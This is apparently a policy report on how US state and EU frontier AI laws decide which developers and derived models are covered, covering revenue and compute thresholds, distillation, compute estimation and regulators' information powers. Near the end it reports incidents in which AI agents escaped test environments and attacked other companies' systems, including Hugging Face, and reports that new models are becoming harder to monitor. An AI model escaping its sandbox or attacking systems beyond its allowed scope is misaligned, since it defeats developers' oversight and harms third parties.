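A spending test might have worked better, especially one that counts planned spending for the current year. Anthropic's 2024 research budget is not public in audited form either, so it is not certain that it exceeded $1 billion. One company is also a small sample. Google would have passed the revenue test in any of these years, and the revenue test works well wherever a large, established business owns the laboratory. It works badly for independent laboratories that grow very quickly, which have produced some of the most capable models.

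### Evidence of revenue and spending

Revenue is easy to establish for a listed company because it publishes audited accounts. Companies as large as Alphabet or Meta are so far above the $500 million threshold that their revenue doesn't need checking. A developer also knows its revenue tier before it begins a training run, so no other criterion can be applied earlier. Staying below the threshold to avoid regulation would be expensive, because the company would have to turn away customers.

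Private companies publish much less. PitchBook's *The S-1 Expected to Price AI* (2026), an assessment for investors, scored Anthropic on five dimensions in June 2026, and three of them depended on disclosures that did not yet exist. But a regulator only needs to know whether a company's revenue is above $500 million. PitchBook also reported that Anthropic had more than 1,000 customers each worth over $1 million a year. Those customers alone would bring in over $1 billion a year, twice the threshold, so partial information can be enough to classify a company well above it.

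For a developer near SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold, coverage can depend on how sales are recorded. Suppose customers pay $600 million for a developer's models through a cloud company, which keeps 20%. The developer's revenue is $600 million if the accounts treat it as the seller, but $480 million if they treat the cloud company as the seller. SB 53 does not define "gross revenues" or require developers to report the figure to the state.

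Revenue is even harder to determine for foreign private companies. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* points out that the state laws can apply to any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states. DeepSeek, for example, grew out of the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer and shares a founder with it. If the two are under common control, the fund's income counts towards the $500 million revenue threshold, but the attorney general of California or Illinois would have trouble finding out how much that income was.

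Research spending is harder to verify than revenue, even for a listed company. Annual accounts usually give one total for research and development, which may include phones, chips and warehouse robots. Under Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition, someone would have to decide which projects have the foreseeable aim of human-level general ability. A company that spends $1.3 billion on AI could describe $400 million of it as work on recommendations and advertising, and report only $900 million. Anthropic's phrase "AI-derived revenue" is similarly hard to apply to a search company that earns its money from advertisements but uses a model to write its answers. The best practical argument for using total revenue is that it doesn't have to be divided this way.

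The delay for fast-growing companies would be simpler to fix. A law could use revenue over the latest four quarters instead of the previous calendar year, and require developers to check it at the end of each quarter. A company like Anthropic in 2025 would then have moved into the heavier tier months earlier, although a laboratory with no sales would still fall outside it.

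## Models derived from other models

Revenue, spending and training compute all measure a developer's own resources, and a developer that builds on another company's model can need very little of them. If the original model took 10^26 operations to train and the new developer adds 10^24, its own work is about 1% of the total, but the finished model may have nearly all of the original's abilities. Counting only the new developer's compute can leave a dangerous model unregulated, but counting the total could impose the duties of a frontier developer on a student who slightly adjusts a downloaded model.

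Developers derive models from other models in three main ways:

- In distillation, a developer trains a "student" model to imitate a "teacher". The student can learn from the teacher's written answers alone, so its developer may need no more access than an ordinary customer has.
- In fine-tuning, a developer starts with the original model's parameters and trains them further. A cheaper version, low-rank adaptation, leaves those parameters alone and trains a small number of added ones.
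- In compression, a developer makes a model cheaper to run. Pruning removes parameters, and quantization stores them less precisely. A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and 35 gigabytes at 4 bits.

These categories overlap. In *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, an external study for the Joint Research Centre, Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025) classify distillation as a kind of fine-tuning, since the student may itself be an existing model. They expect compression to make a model somewhat worse, but a compressed model can run on cheaper hardware, so more people can use it.

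### Descent from a frontier model

The original RAISE Act, as published by the New York State Senate, counted a model distilled from a frontier model as a frontier model too if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million. At the prices in the earlier cost examples, $5 million buys about 3.6 × 10^24 operations. The clause could therefore cover a model with about 4% of the compute that the act otherwise required.

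Under the act, knowledge distillation meant any supervised learning technique that used a larger model, or its output, to train a smaller one "with similar or equivalent capabilities". This definition left several ways out:

- Supervised learning means training on examples of the desired output. If the teacher instead graded the student's own attempts, and the developer trained the student on those grades by reinforcement learning, the clause arguably did not apply.
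- The student had to be smaller than the teacher. For two closed models, outsiders usually know neither size.
- The student's capabilities had to be similar to the teacher's, but the act had no measure of similarity.
- The teacher had to be a frontier model because of its own compute and cost. A model distilled from a distilled model was therefore exempt.

The clause would also have affected few companies, because the act's duties applied only to developers that had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models. A startup that spent $6 million on each distilled model could have made 16 of them without taking on any duties. The clause would mainly have extended the act to the small versions that large developers make of their own flagship models. An earlier New York State Senate print included the $5 million minimum in the definition of a large developer.

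New York dropped the clause along with the cost tests in March 2026. California's law, the model for the new version, has no equivalent.

### Added compute

California's SB 53 treats derived models differently. Its compute total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes that a developer makes to an earlier foundation model. New York's amended law does the same, according to Morrison Foerster. A developer that trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and later updates it with another 2 × 10^25 therefore exceeds the 10^26 threshold.

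It is less clear how SB 53 applies when a second company modifies a model. If the company adds 10^24 operations to a published model that took 1.2 × 10^26 to train, the modified model seems to qualify as a frontier model. But SB 53 defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations to train such a model. The second company has used far fewer, so it probably has no duties under the law.

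Under its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission treats a company that modifies another company's model as the provider of a new model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The "indicative criterion" for such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

The Commission's threshold for modifiers, a third of the original model's training compute, is high. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the number of training tokens, so if the modifier trains all the parameters, the threshold amounts to a third of the original training data. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the modifier would need more than 5 trillion. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

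A modifier often does not know how much compute the original model took. If it cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, the Commission substitutes a fixed threshold:

| Original model | Threshold if its compute is known | Threshold if its compute is unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Systemic-risk model | One third of its compute | 3.3 × 10^24 (a third of 10^25) |
| Other general-purpose model | One third of its compute | 3.3 × 10^22 (a third of 10^23) |

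The substitutes are usually stricter. If a systemic-risk model took 3 × 10^26 operations to train, a modifier that knows this can add up to 10^26 before meeting the criterion, while one that doesn't can add only a thirtieth as much. Modifiers therefore have good reason to find out the original figure. The Commission accepts estimates with an error of up to 30%, but estimates from benchmark scores are usually much less accurate, so a modifier without training details may still have to use the substitute.

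If the original is a systemic-risk model and the modifier becomes the provider of the new version, the Commission presumes that this version has high-impact capabilities too. The modifier must then notify the Commission and take on the safety duties. For other general-purpose models, the modifier's documentation duties cover only the modification, such as the new training data.

The one-third rule leaves gaps. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the guidelines do not specify whether to add up the compute used in successive modifications. A company could make four modifications, each using 10% of the original compute, and argue that none exceeded a third. A modification below the one-third threshold can also take a model past 10^25 operations without making the modifier its provider. Suppose a company adds 2.5 × 10^24 operations to a model that took 8 × 10^24. The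 Commission counts the compute behind inherited parameters, so the total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the addition is only 31% of the original.

Compute is an especially poor measure of changes that remove something. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that it is much easier to remove skills or knowledge from a model than to add them. A model's habit of refusing dangerous requests may also be easier to remove than to add, and losing it could greatly increase the risk. The word "indicative" allows the European Commission to treat such a modification as significant. But the Commission's *General FAQ* describes the rule more strictly, saying that modifiers become providers only when they use more than a third of the original compute.

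A developer that builds on another model's parameters must count the compute used to train that model. In distillation, a developer instead trains its model on the answers of another model, the teacher. It can leave out the compute used to train the teacher, but must count the compute used to generate non-public training data, including answers it discards.

A provider's own updates never create a new model under the guidelines. The European Commission's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* (2025) had proposed treating an update as a distinct model if it used more than a third of the relevant legal threshold, or about 3 × 10^24 operations for a systemic-risk model. The Commission dropped this proposal from the final guidelines. In its FAQ, it explains that it is still hard to say which modifications matter enough to create a new model.

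### Changed behaviour

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change in the model's behaviour directly. A tester runs the original and modified models through the ADeLe method and gives each model a capability level in each of four broad cognitive domains. The distance between the models is the sum of the absolute differences between their levels. If the original has levels of 5, 4, 5 and 3, and the modified model has 5, 4, 6 and 4, the distance is 0 + 0 + 1 + 1 = 2. A regulator would treat the modified model as new if the distance exceeded a threshold, which the researchers leave policymakers to choose.

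They considered using only the largest single difference, which would be 1 in this example, but preferred the sum because it reflects repeated changes. If two modifications each raise the same capability by one level, the distance from the original is 2. A regulator that always compared the latest version with the original could therefore catch a company that split a large modification into small steps.

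They also describe a comparison of individual answers, called Chance Adjusted Probability Agreement (CAPA). Two good models will often agree simply because both are right, so the measure subtracts the agreement expected from independent models:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly. Independent models would both be right 64% of the time and choose the same wrong answer about 1.3% of the time, for an expected agreement of 65.3%. If the models actually agree on 90% of the questions, CAPA is (0.90 − 0.653) ÷ (1 − 0.653), or about 0.71. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. The full version of CAPA uses the probability each model assigns to every option.

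Pacchiardi and colleagues prefer capability levels because the AI Act defines general-purpose models by their broad abilities. Using these levels makes sense for deciding whether a general-purpose model is new, but less sense for finding a dangerous one. Fine-tuning on virology might hardly change the four broad levels. Comparing answers to virology questions would be more likely to reveal the fine-tuning, though a regulator would have to know which field to test. Neither method is designed to measure a change in the model's willingness to help, which Pacchiardi and colleagues leave for future work.

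Testing every modified model would also be expensive, so the study proposes looking for cheaper indicators. For example, researchers would quantize several models to 8, 6 and 4 bits and measure how much their capabilities changed. If the number of bits reliably predicted the change, a regulator could use it instead of testing each model. The Commission's one-third rule is a similar shortcut, but the guidelines base it on an expectation about how models will change and don't cite such experiments.

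### One model and three derivatives

Suppose a company trains a model with 500 billion parameters on 40 trillion tokens. This takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations and costs $167 million at the same prices as before. The company publishes the parameters, and a startup makes three models from them.

To make the distilled model, the startup trains 60 billion new parameters on 12 trillion tokens, which takes 4.3 × 10^24 operations and costs $6 million. One trillion of those 12 trillion tokens are the better half of two trillion generated by the original model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so generating all two trillion adds 2 × 10^24 operations to the EU total. The startup also fine-tunes the original on 400 billion tokens of biology text and quantizes another copy to 4 bits. The capability distances are invented, with a threshold of 3.

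| | Distilled | Fine-tuned | Quantized |
|---|---|---|---|
| Startup's training compute | 4.3 × 10^24 | 1.2 × 10^24 | None |
| Original RAISE Act's distillation clause | Frontier model, if its capabilities are similar enough | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| SB 53 | Below 10^26 | Probably a frontier model, but the startup is not a frontier developer | Same as fine-tuned |
| EU guidelines | New model at 6.3 × 10^24, below 10^25 | 1% of the original, so the startup is not its provider | No added training, so the startup is not its provider |
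| Distance from the original | 2, not distinct | 0.5, not distinct | 1.5, not distinct |

The startup has no frontier duties under these rules for any of the three models. Even the original RAISE Act would have imposed them only if the startup had already spent more than $100 million on frontier models. In the EU, the Commission could still designate the distilled model.

Similar behaviour has different implications for fine-tuned and distilled models. If a fine-tuned model behaves like the original, there is some reason to leave responsibility with the original developer, which has already assessed a very similar model. If a distilled model behaves like a regulated one, the similarity is a reason to regulate it too, and the original developer may not know that it exists.

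### Proof of distillation

A rule based on descent is hard to apply when a developer denies that its model descends from another. The student model's developer has the training data, and the teacher model's developer has records of customers' requests. If the student's developer downloaded the teacher and ran it on its own computers, there may be no outside record.

OpenAI told the *Financial Times* in January 2025 that it had seen some evidence of distillation and suspected DeepSeek, but it gave no details. Even if the suspicion was correct, the RAISE Act's clause would probably not have applied, because Epoch AI had not yet estimated any model's training compute at more than 10^26 operations. In February 2026, OpenAI told a committee of the US House of Representatives that accounts linked to DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions, including through third parties.

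Anthropic published more detail later that month in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*. It accused DeepSeek and two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. Its evidence included internet addresses, data about the requests and, in some cases, information from other companies.

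DeepSeek's most specific public answer seems to predate the 2026 accusations. In exchanges with reviewers of its R1 paper, published in *Nature* in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers denied that R1 had learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models. They acknowledged that they had trained its base model on web pages, which can include text generated by other companies' models.

Anthropic's records, if accurate, are good evidence that someone collected Claude's answers on a large scale, but weaker evidence of what the accused companies did with those answers or how much their models improved as a result. If the 150,000 exchanges averaged 2,000 tokens, they would total 300 million tokens. That is a tiny share of a modern training set, though a small number of well-chosen examples can matter a lot in post-training. Outsiders cannot check the records, and both accusers compete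 with the companies they accused.

Similar outputs cannot prove that one model was derived from another either. A model may call itself ChatGPT because its developer trained it on ChatGPT's answers, or because the web is full of conversations with ChatGPT. Two models may make the same mistakes because their developers used the same websites, bought data from the same supplier or trained them to imitate the same third model. Goel and colleagues, who devised the CAPA similarity measure, found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable, so similarity is weaker evidence of derivation among the leading models. CAPA also gives the same score regardless of the order in which two models are compared, so a high score cannot show which was derived from the other.

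A company could strengthen its case that a rival distilled its model by giving rare, arbitrary answers only to certain suspicious accounts. If the rival's model later gave the same answers, and nobody had published them in the meantime, the match would probably not be a coincidence. Fine-tuning is easier to prove when both models are open-weight, because anyone can compare their parameters. That comparison may not reveal distillation, because a student model with newly trained parameters need not share any with its teacher.

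## Obtaining evidence that developers do not publish

Developers usually hold the proof of distillation in their own files, along with most of the evidence for the other criteria. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), the fullest survey of what developers choose to publish, checked 13 companies against 100 kinds of disclosure about their flagship models. The average score was 41 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier, partly because the team had replaced most of its questions or made them stricter. The share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% in 2024 to 30%, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

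To estimate training compute, an outsider needs to know the model's size, the amount of training data, or the chips and time used. The table shows what share of the relevant disclosures nine of the companies made.

| Company | Compute | Training data's size and contents | Basic facts about the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Anthropic | 0% | 0% | 25% |
| Google | 11% | 0% | 0% |
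| xAI | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 11% | 20% | 75% |
| Meta | 22% | 20% | 75% |
| DeepSeek | 44% | 20% | 75% |
| Writer | 100% | 40% | 75% |
| IBM | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Only IBM and Writer disclosed the compute used in the final training run, and frontier AI laws are not aimed at models like theirs. IBM reported that its final pre-training run cost $2 million, and Writer spent about $6 million on compute. At $2 per chip-hour and 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second per chip, those amounts would pay for roughly 1.4 × 10^24 and 4.3 × 10^24 operations, both below the EU threshold. Wan and colleagues found that developers are most secretive about the models thought to have used the most compute.

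Evidence for other criteria is just as scarce. No company gave detailed figures for how much people used its flagship model, and none disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. Only IBM and Writer gave a total cost. Companies can also stop publishing figures they used to disclose. AI21 Labs disclosed 6 × 10^23 operations for its 2024 model but gave no figure for the next one.

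These results describe models that were current in May 2025, and no later edition of the index seems to have appeared. They also cover only public disclosure, so a company that scored zero may still have given its figures to a regulator.

Epoch AI's records show a similar gap among smaller models. Its *Large-Scale AI Models* (2024) counted 127 models known to exceed 10^23 operations and 94 more that probably did but had no confirmed figure. An earlier count had 81 in the first group and 86 in the second. The European Commission's guidelines use the 10^23 level as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The charts in Epoch AI's online explorer show only models with a compute estimate, so they can omit the most secretive developers entirely.

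### Two ways to estimate compute

Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes two main methods for calculating training compute when a developer has not reported it. One is the usual rule of thumb, which counts the operations that the model's design and data imply:

Training compute = 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of operations that training performs per parameter for each token. Processing a token means multiplying each parameter by a number and adding the result to a running total, which takes two operations. Training then works backwards through the model to calculate how each parameter should change, which takes about four more. If the developer goes through the same data more than once, each pass counts.

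Many recent models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. The formula should include only these active parameters. If a model had 1.6 trillion parameters but used 400 billion per token, an outsider who put the total into the formula would overestimate its compute by a factor of four.

Take a model with 4 × 10^11 active parameters and a best guess of 1.5 × 10^13 training tokens:

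6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

If the token count could be wrong by a factor of three either way, the true count is between 5 × 10^12 and 4.5 × 10^13, and the compute is between 1.2 × 10^25 and 1.08 × 10^26.

The model is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 across the whole range. We cannot tell whether it is above California's threshold of 10^26, because the top of the range is just over that line. The developer would have had to use more than about 42 trillion tokens to cross it, which looks unlikely (the chance would be about 3.5% if every ratio within the range were equally probable). The estimate is therefore not enough to hold the developer to the duties of a frontier developer, but it does not rule out that those duties apply.

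This example assumes that the outsider knows the number of active parameters, which is usually not the case for closed models. If that number could also be wrong by a factor of two either way, the range widens to between 6 × 10^24 and 2.16 × 10^26, and the outsider can no longer tell even whether the model exceeds the EU threshold. The formula also omits some compute that the law counts, such as that used to generate synthetic data, so the legal total may be higher than the estimate.

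The other method starts from the hardware:

Training compute = chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's advertised speed that a real training run achieves. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. Suppose a developer used 15,000 chips for 70 days, and each chip had a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second, the figure that Epoch uses for Nvidia's H800.

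| Utilisation | Training compute |
|---|---|
| 15% | 1.3 × 10^25 |
| 30% | 2.7 × 10^25 |
| 40% | 3.6 × 10^25 |
| 50% | 4.5 × 10^25 |

Epoch AI's estimation guide gives 30% to 50% as typical utilization for large runs. However, its analysis of research spending assumes 15% to 35% for pre-training and only 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning, in which the model spends much of its time generating text. The growth of reinforcement learning has therefore made this method less precise. Chips also run faster when they calculate with lower-precision numbers, so an outsider who guesses the wrong number format may use the wrong peak speed.

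Epoch prefers to count operations when it has enough information, because the hardware method usually requires assuming a utilisation rate. But the hardware method can draw on evidence that is harder to hide, since a large cluster needs a building and a power supply. Epoch estimates a cluster's power draw by multiplying the rated power of its chips by 1.82 for the surrounding servers, and then by 1.08 (its 2025 figure) for cooling and other losses in the building. Working backwards from a site's power draw gives a rough number of chips. A chip rated at 700 watts accounts for about 1.4 kilowatts in all, so a site that draws 21 megawatts could hold about 15,000 such chips.

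A power figure does not show what the chips were doing, though, and most of a company's research computing may have gone into work other than the model in question. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a March 2026 article by Denain and Wu whose title states that final training runs account for a minority of spending on research compute. The article used new evidence from the stock-market listings of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. A company's total stock of chips therefore gives something closer to an upper limit on a model's training compute than an estimate of it. A company that sells shares to the public has to describe its spending, so developers can end up disclosing such information for reasons unconnected with AI law.

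### How large an estimate has to be

Epoch grades its records by uncertainty, and each grade corresponds to a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time. "Confident" means within a factor of 3, "Likely" within a factor of 10 and "Speculative" within a factor of about 31. An estimate based almost entirely on plausible guesses about chips and training time typically gets the lowest grade. Epoch gives GPT-4 as an example because its estimate relies on second-hand reports.

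The table uses these grades to show how high an estimate must be for its whole range to lie above each legal threshold.

| Grade | Clearly above 10^25 | Clearly above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10^26 | 10^27 |
| Speculative | 3.1 × 10^26 | 3.1 × 10^27 |

When the training compute of a closed model can only be estimated speculatively, an outsider would need an estimate of 3.1 × 10^27 operations to be reasonably sure that California's law applied. Outside estimates will therefore identify the largest models but leave doubt about any model near the threshold. They are more useful in Europe, where the threshold is lower and more of today's leading models are well above it.

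### Compute inferred from test scores

When nothing is known about a model's size, data or hardware, Epoch can estimate its compute from benchmark results. For each benchmark, Epoch fits an S-shaped curve relating score to compute, using models for which both are known. It then uses the curve to convert the unknown model's score into a compute estimate. To test the method, Epoch withholds some of the results and checks that the estimates stay reasonable. It also advises restricting the comparison to models trained with similarly efficient algorithms, since a newer model may reach the same score with far fewer operations.

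Compute estimates derived from test scores can't be used to prove capability. Suppose a closed model scores 85% on a set of tests, and other models with that score were trained with about 2 × 10^25 operations. A regulator might infer that the closed model probably used a similar amount, which exceeds the EU threshold, and conclude that it must be highly capable. But the compute figure adds no evidence beyond the score it was calculated from. If leaked questions inflated the score, they also inflated the compute estimate, which then appears to confirm the score.

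Epoch takes the same precaution in its own research. It marks all estimates that came from benchmarks and recommends leaving them out of any study of how benchmarks relate to compute. Otherwise, the results would partly reproduce the curve used to make the estimates.

Estimating training compute from benchmark scores still has a legitimate use under California's law, where the question is only whether training took more than 10^26 operations. The estimate is real but weak evidence of that, and it is weakest for distilled models, which score high for the compute that went into them. In the EU, the legal test is capability, so a regulator that sees a high score would do better to rely on the score itself and consider designation.

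Regulators can also use test scores to decide, with little effort, which developers to question. When Epoch AI searched for undisclosed models above 10^25 operations, it looked for models that scored at least as well as the weakest of the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra. It also searched two leaderboards of Chinese models to find developers that its usual sources might overlook. A regulator with the power to demand answers could run the same search every month and write to each developer it identified.

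### What the AI Office can demand

The EU's AI Office can demand unpublished information from a wide group of companies. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, as Mondaq describes it, the Commission can require a provider of a general-purpose model to hand over its documentation and any other information needed to show compliance with Articles 53 and 55. Article 55 contains the duties for systemic-risk models, but Article 53 applies to providers of general-purpose models more broadly. The Commission can therefore question a provider before anyone knows whether its model belongs to the systemic-risk class. It only needs to establish that the model is general-purpose, which is much easier. The model in the worked example, with 4 × 10^11 active parameters, would have passed 10^23 operations after training on 42 billion tokens, less than 1% of the lowest estimate of its training data.

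The AI Office can ask a provider for its training compute figure and how it calculated it. This largely solves the problem of a provider that puts its own compute at 9 × 10^24 FLOP and sends no notification. In each request, the Office must state the legal basis and purpose, specify the information required, set a deadline and warn of possible fines.

The AI Office can also check a provider's answer. Suppose the provider of the 400-billion-parameter model reports 9 × 10^24 operations, which by the usual formula implies 3.75 trillion training tokens. The AI Office could then ask for the number of chip-hours and learn from the invoices that the run took 25 million, the same as 15,000 chips for 70 days. For the reported total to be right, the chips would have had to run at about 10% of their peak speed. That is below Epoch's whole range for pre-training, so either the token count is wrong or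 the provider would have to explain why the chips ran so slowly.

A provider that reports less training compute than its chip-hours suggest might have a good explanation. Reinforcement learning often runs at 10% utilisation or less, and some of the chips may have been idle or doing other work. But the provider would have to show records of this, and a false compute figure would have to be consistent with the parameters, tokens, chip-hours and bills. Falsifying all of these consistently is harder than falsifying one number, particularly when employees and suppliers know some of the true figures.

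Article 91 of the EU AI Act covers requests for information to the provider of a model, not to the company that rented out the chips. The AI Office might therefore have to rely on compute suppliers to cooperate voluntarily. It would often know which supplier to ask, because nine of the 13 companies in the transparency index name theirs. If a developer owns its chips, there is no outside supplier to ask.

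If the information it receives is insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model itself under Article 92 of the Act. It can request access through an API or other technical means, including the source code. The Office could use this access to confirm the number of parameters and see what the model can do, but not to learn how many tokens the developer trained it on.

Article 92 is harder to use than Article 91 before a model is classified. It permits evaluations to investigate systemic risks only for models already in the systemic-risk class. To evaluate any other model, the AI Office has to argue that the provider's answers were insufficient to judge whether it complied. A small developer with an unusually capable model could answer every question fully and truthfully, show that it used 8 × 10^24 operations, and then object to an evaluation on the grounds that no information was missing.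 The AI Office could reply that it still lacked the information needed to compare the model's capabilities with those of the best models. That seems a fair reading, but nobody has tested it. In the meantime, the AI Office could use the model as any customer does. The difficulty would be most serious for a model that the developer offered to only a few clients, or whose safeguards hid what it could do.

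Under Article 101, a provider that intentionally or negligently ignores a request, answers it inaccurately or incompletely, or obstructs an evaluation can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* specifies that the higher amount applies. The maximum is therefore €600 million for a company with €20 billion in turnover and €15 million for one with €100 million. The second fine is 15% of a year's sales, so ignoring a request can be expensive for small developers too. The penalty does not depend on the model's class, so a provider can be fined for a false answer about a model that turns out to be well below the threshold.

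Fines matter less to a developer with no assets or sales in Europe. According to Mondaq, the AI Office can also restrict a model's availability in the EU in serious cases. This is a strong threat to a developer that sells a closed model as a service, but it has little force if thousands of people have already downloaded an open-weight model.

The AI Office can also get information without asking the provider. Companies that build on a general-purpose model have a right under Article 89(2) to complain that its provider has broken the rules, and they may know how many parameters the model has. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Office has launched a complaint tool, a whistleblower tool and a reporting channel for such companies. People can use these without first proving a model's class.

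### The requests of August 2026

The AI Office first requested information under Article 91 three weeks after its enforcement powers began. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers, dates the requests to 24 August 2026, while Mondaq gives 29 August. The earlier date is probably right, since a provider's lawyer would have seen the letters. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* first reported the requests after Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, confirmed them.

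The August letters were titled "Simple request for information". Under the Commission's procedures for AI systems, as distinct from models, a company does not have to answer a simple request, but it can be fined for giving a misleading answer. Mondaq describes requests to model providers as binding and lists ignoring one as grounds for a fine. It is not clear from public accounts whether the title was meant to indicate that replying was optional.

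The safety questions covered how providers protect their models against threats from outsiders, staff and AI itself; what other safety measures they have; how they use independent experts to test models; and how they monitor models after release. Other questions covered copyright and training data. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported in October that the recipients included Chinese companies and that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 firms. Some of these firms may not have received safety questions, since Mondaq ties the figure of 30 to the copyright requests.

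None of the published accounts mentions a question about training compute or about whether a model belongs in the systemic-risk class. Mätzler reports that providers of systemic-risk models received additional questions about Article 55, so the AI Office must have had a working list of those providers before it wrote to them. It may have compiled the list from notifications, signatories to the safety chapter of the code of practice, or its own estimates. A developer that had wrongly left itself out would presumably have received only the ordinary questions, unless the Office had noticed the omission.

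ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen told journalists in Lisbon in November that the AI Office was analysing the companies' answers. On Friday 6 November, the office sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about incidents in which their models had escaped from test environments and attacked other companies' systems. In the best-known case, more than 700 agents running on two OpenAI models worked together to break into the AI platform Hugging Face. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had affected Europe. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission also asked how the two companies had changed their safety practices in response, and about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

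As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have published any of the replies, and no finding, compulsory evaluation or fine has been reported. Virkkunen said that requests for information always come first and that formal investigations could follow.

Her account of the incidents shows that asking developers for information is useful but has limits. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported incidents, as the Act requires, but the Commission still lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She added that the companies sometimes did not know what their agents were doing. Legal powers cannot make a developer disclose information it does not have. However, a company whose systems an AI agent has attacked has its own records of the attack. These are evidence of what the model can do, and the developer cannot withhold them.

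In an open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk, the AI policy organisations The Future Society, CeSIA and Pour Demain argue that the most demanding duties depend on providers' own declarations, and that the EU should build the capacity to verify claims about compute use and test results. These are the right claims to verify for classification, because a wrong compute figure can keep a model out of the regulated class and a wrong test result can hide the mistake.

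Martino Lena (2026) points out in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that an answer can be accurate and still depend on a judgment the developer made alone. When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's capabilities, it counted refusals as successes, on the assumption that the model could have done the tasks it declined. This was the cautious choice, since a developer that counted refusals as failures would report a lower capability from the same test. Martino Lena proposes that the AI Office publish a list of the points at which such judgments arise and require every provider to state what it decided at each one. For classification, the list would include which runs a provider counted as training and how it treated refusals and failed attempts.

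She also mentions a Hungarian proposal to place EU safety teams inside frontier laboratories. The teams could see training logs as the developer produced them, which would be far better evidence than a letter. But the EU would first have to decide which laboratories to place them in, so the proposal would do little to find developers not yet identified.

### Evidence under the state laws

California, New York and Illinois do not require developers of a broad class of general-purpose models to keep documentation and answer questions. Their frontier laws create sources of evidence, but these are mostly available only if a developer has passed 10^26 training operations.

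New York's amended act requires a large frontier developer to file a statement with the state that identifies the company and its owners. This helps officials know whom to contact and whom to charge for the cost of oversight. But the developer decides for itself whether the duty applies. If the company behind the model in the worked example believes, or claims to believe, that it used 9 × 10^25 operations, it files nothing, and the state has no figure to dispute. An official could still compare the list of companies that filed with an outside list of the strongest models. A developer that appeared only on the outside list would be worth contacting.

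Whistleblowers can reveal compute figures that developers do not publish, because an employee may know the figure when no official does. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger or a breach of the act to the authorities. This protection applies if the company is in fact a frontier developer, even if nobody has established that it is. For example, an employee who knows that the true figure is 1.2 × 10^26 operations is protected even while the company publicly denies being covered.

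SB 53's whistleblower protection has two gaps that matter for classification. First, it covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. The engineers who operate the cluster are the most likely to know how many operations a training run took, but they may have no such responsibility. Second, an employee who is wrong about the number bears the risk. If the total was 9.5 × 10^25, the company was not a frontier developer and the protection never applied. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, helps with both gaps because it covers employees of any company who have reasonable cause to believe they are reporting a violation. A cautious engineer would still want a lawyer's opinion before reporting a number from a log file, which is a substantial burden.

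Illinois's independent audits, which begin in 2028, should produce better evidence than filings or chance disclosures, because auditors can examine records on a company's premises and compare them with what it has published. But auditors will not visit a company that claims to be below the threshold.

Audits could nevertheless uncover models that a covered developer has left off its own list of frontier models. An auditor would find such a model by starting from the computing cluster's records and identifying which model each large training run produced, but would miss it by checking only how the company treats the listed models. Illinois's audits will be much more useful for classification if auditors start from the cluster's records.

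Attorneys general also have powers outside the frontier laws. California's attorney general can issue subpoenas in an investigation under the state's general law, before bringing a case or proving a violation. Virkkunen mentioned in November that several American states were already investigating AI incidents. A subpoena could quickly settle the worked example, since the developer would have to produce its token count. The attorney general would need a reason to pick that developer and might face a court dispute over whether the demand was relevant. An outside estimate whose range crosses 10^26, even barely, seems a good enough reason to request the token count, though it would be far too weak to win a case.

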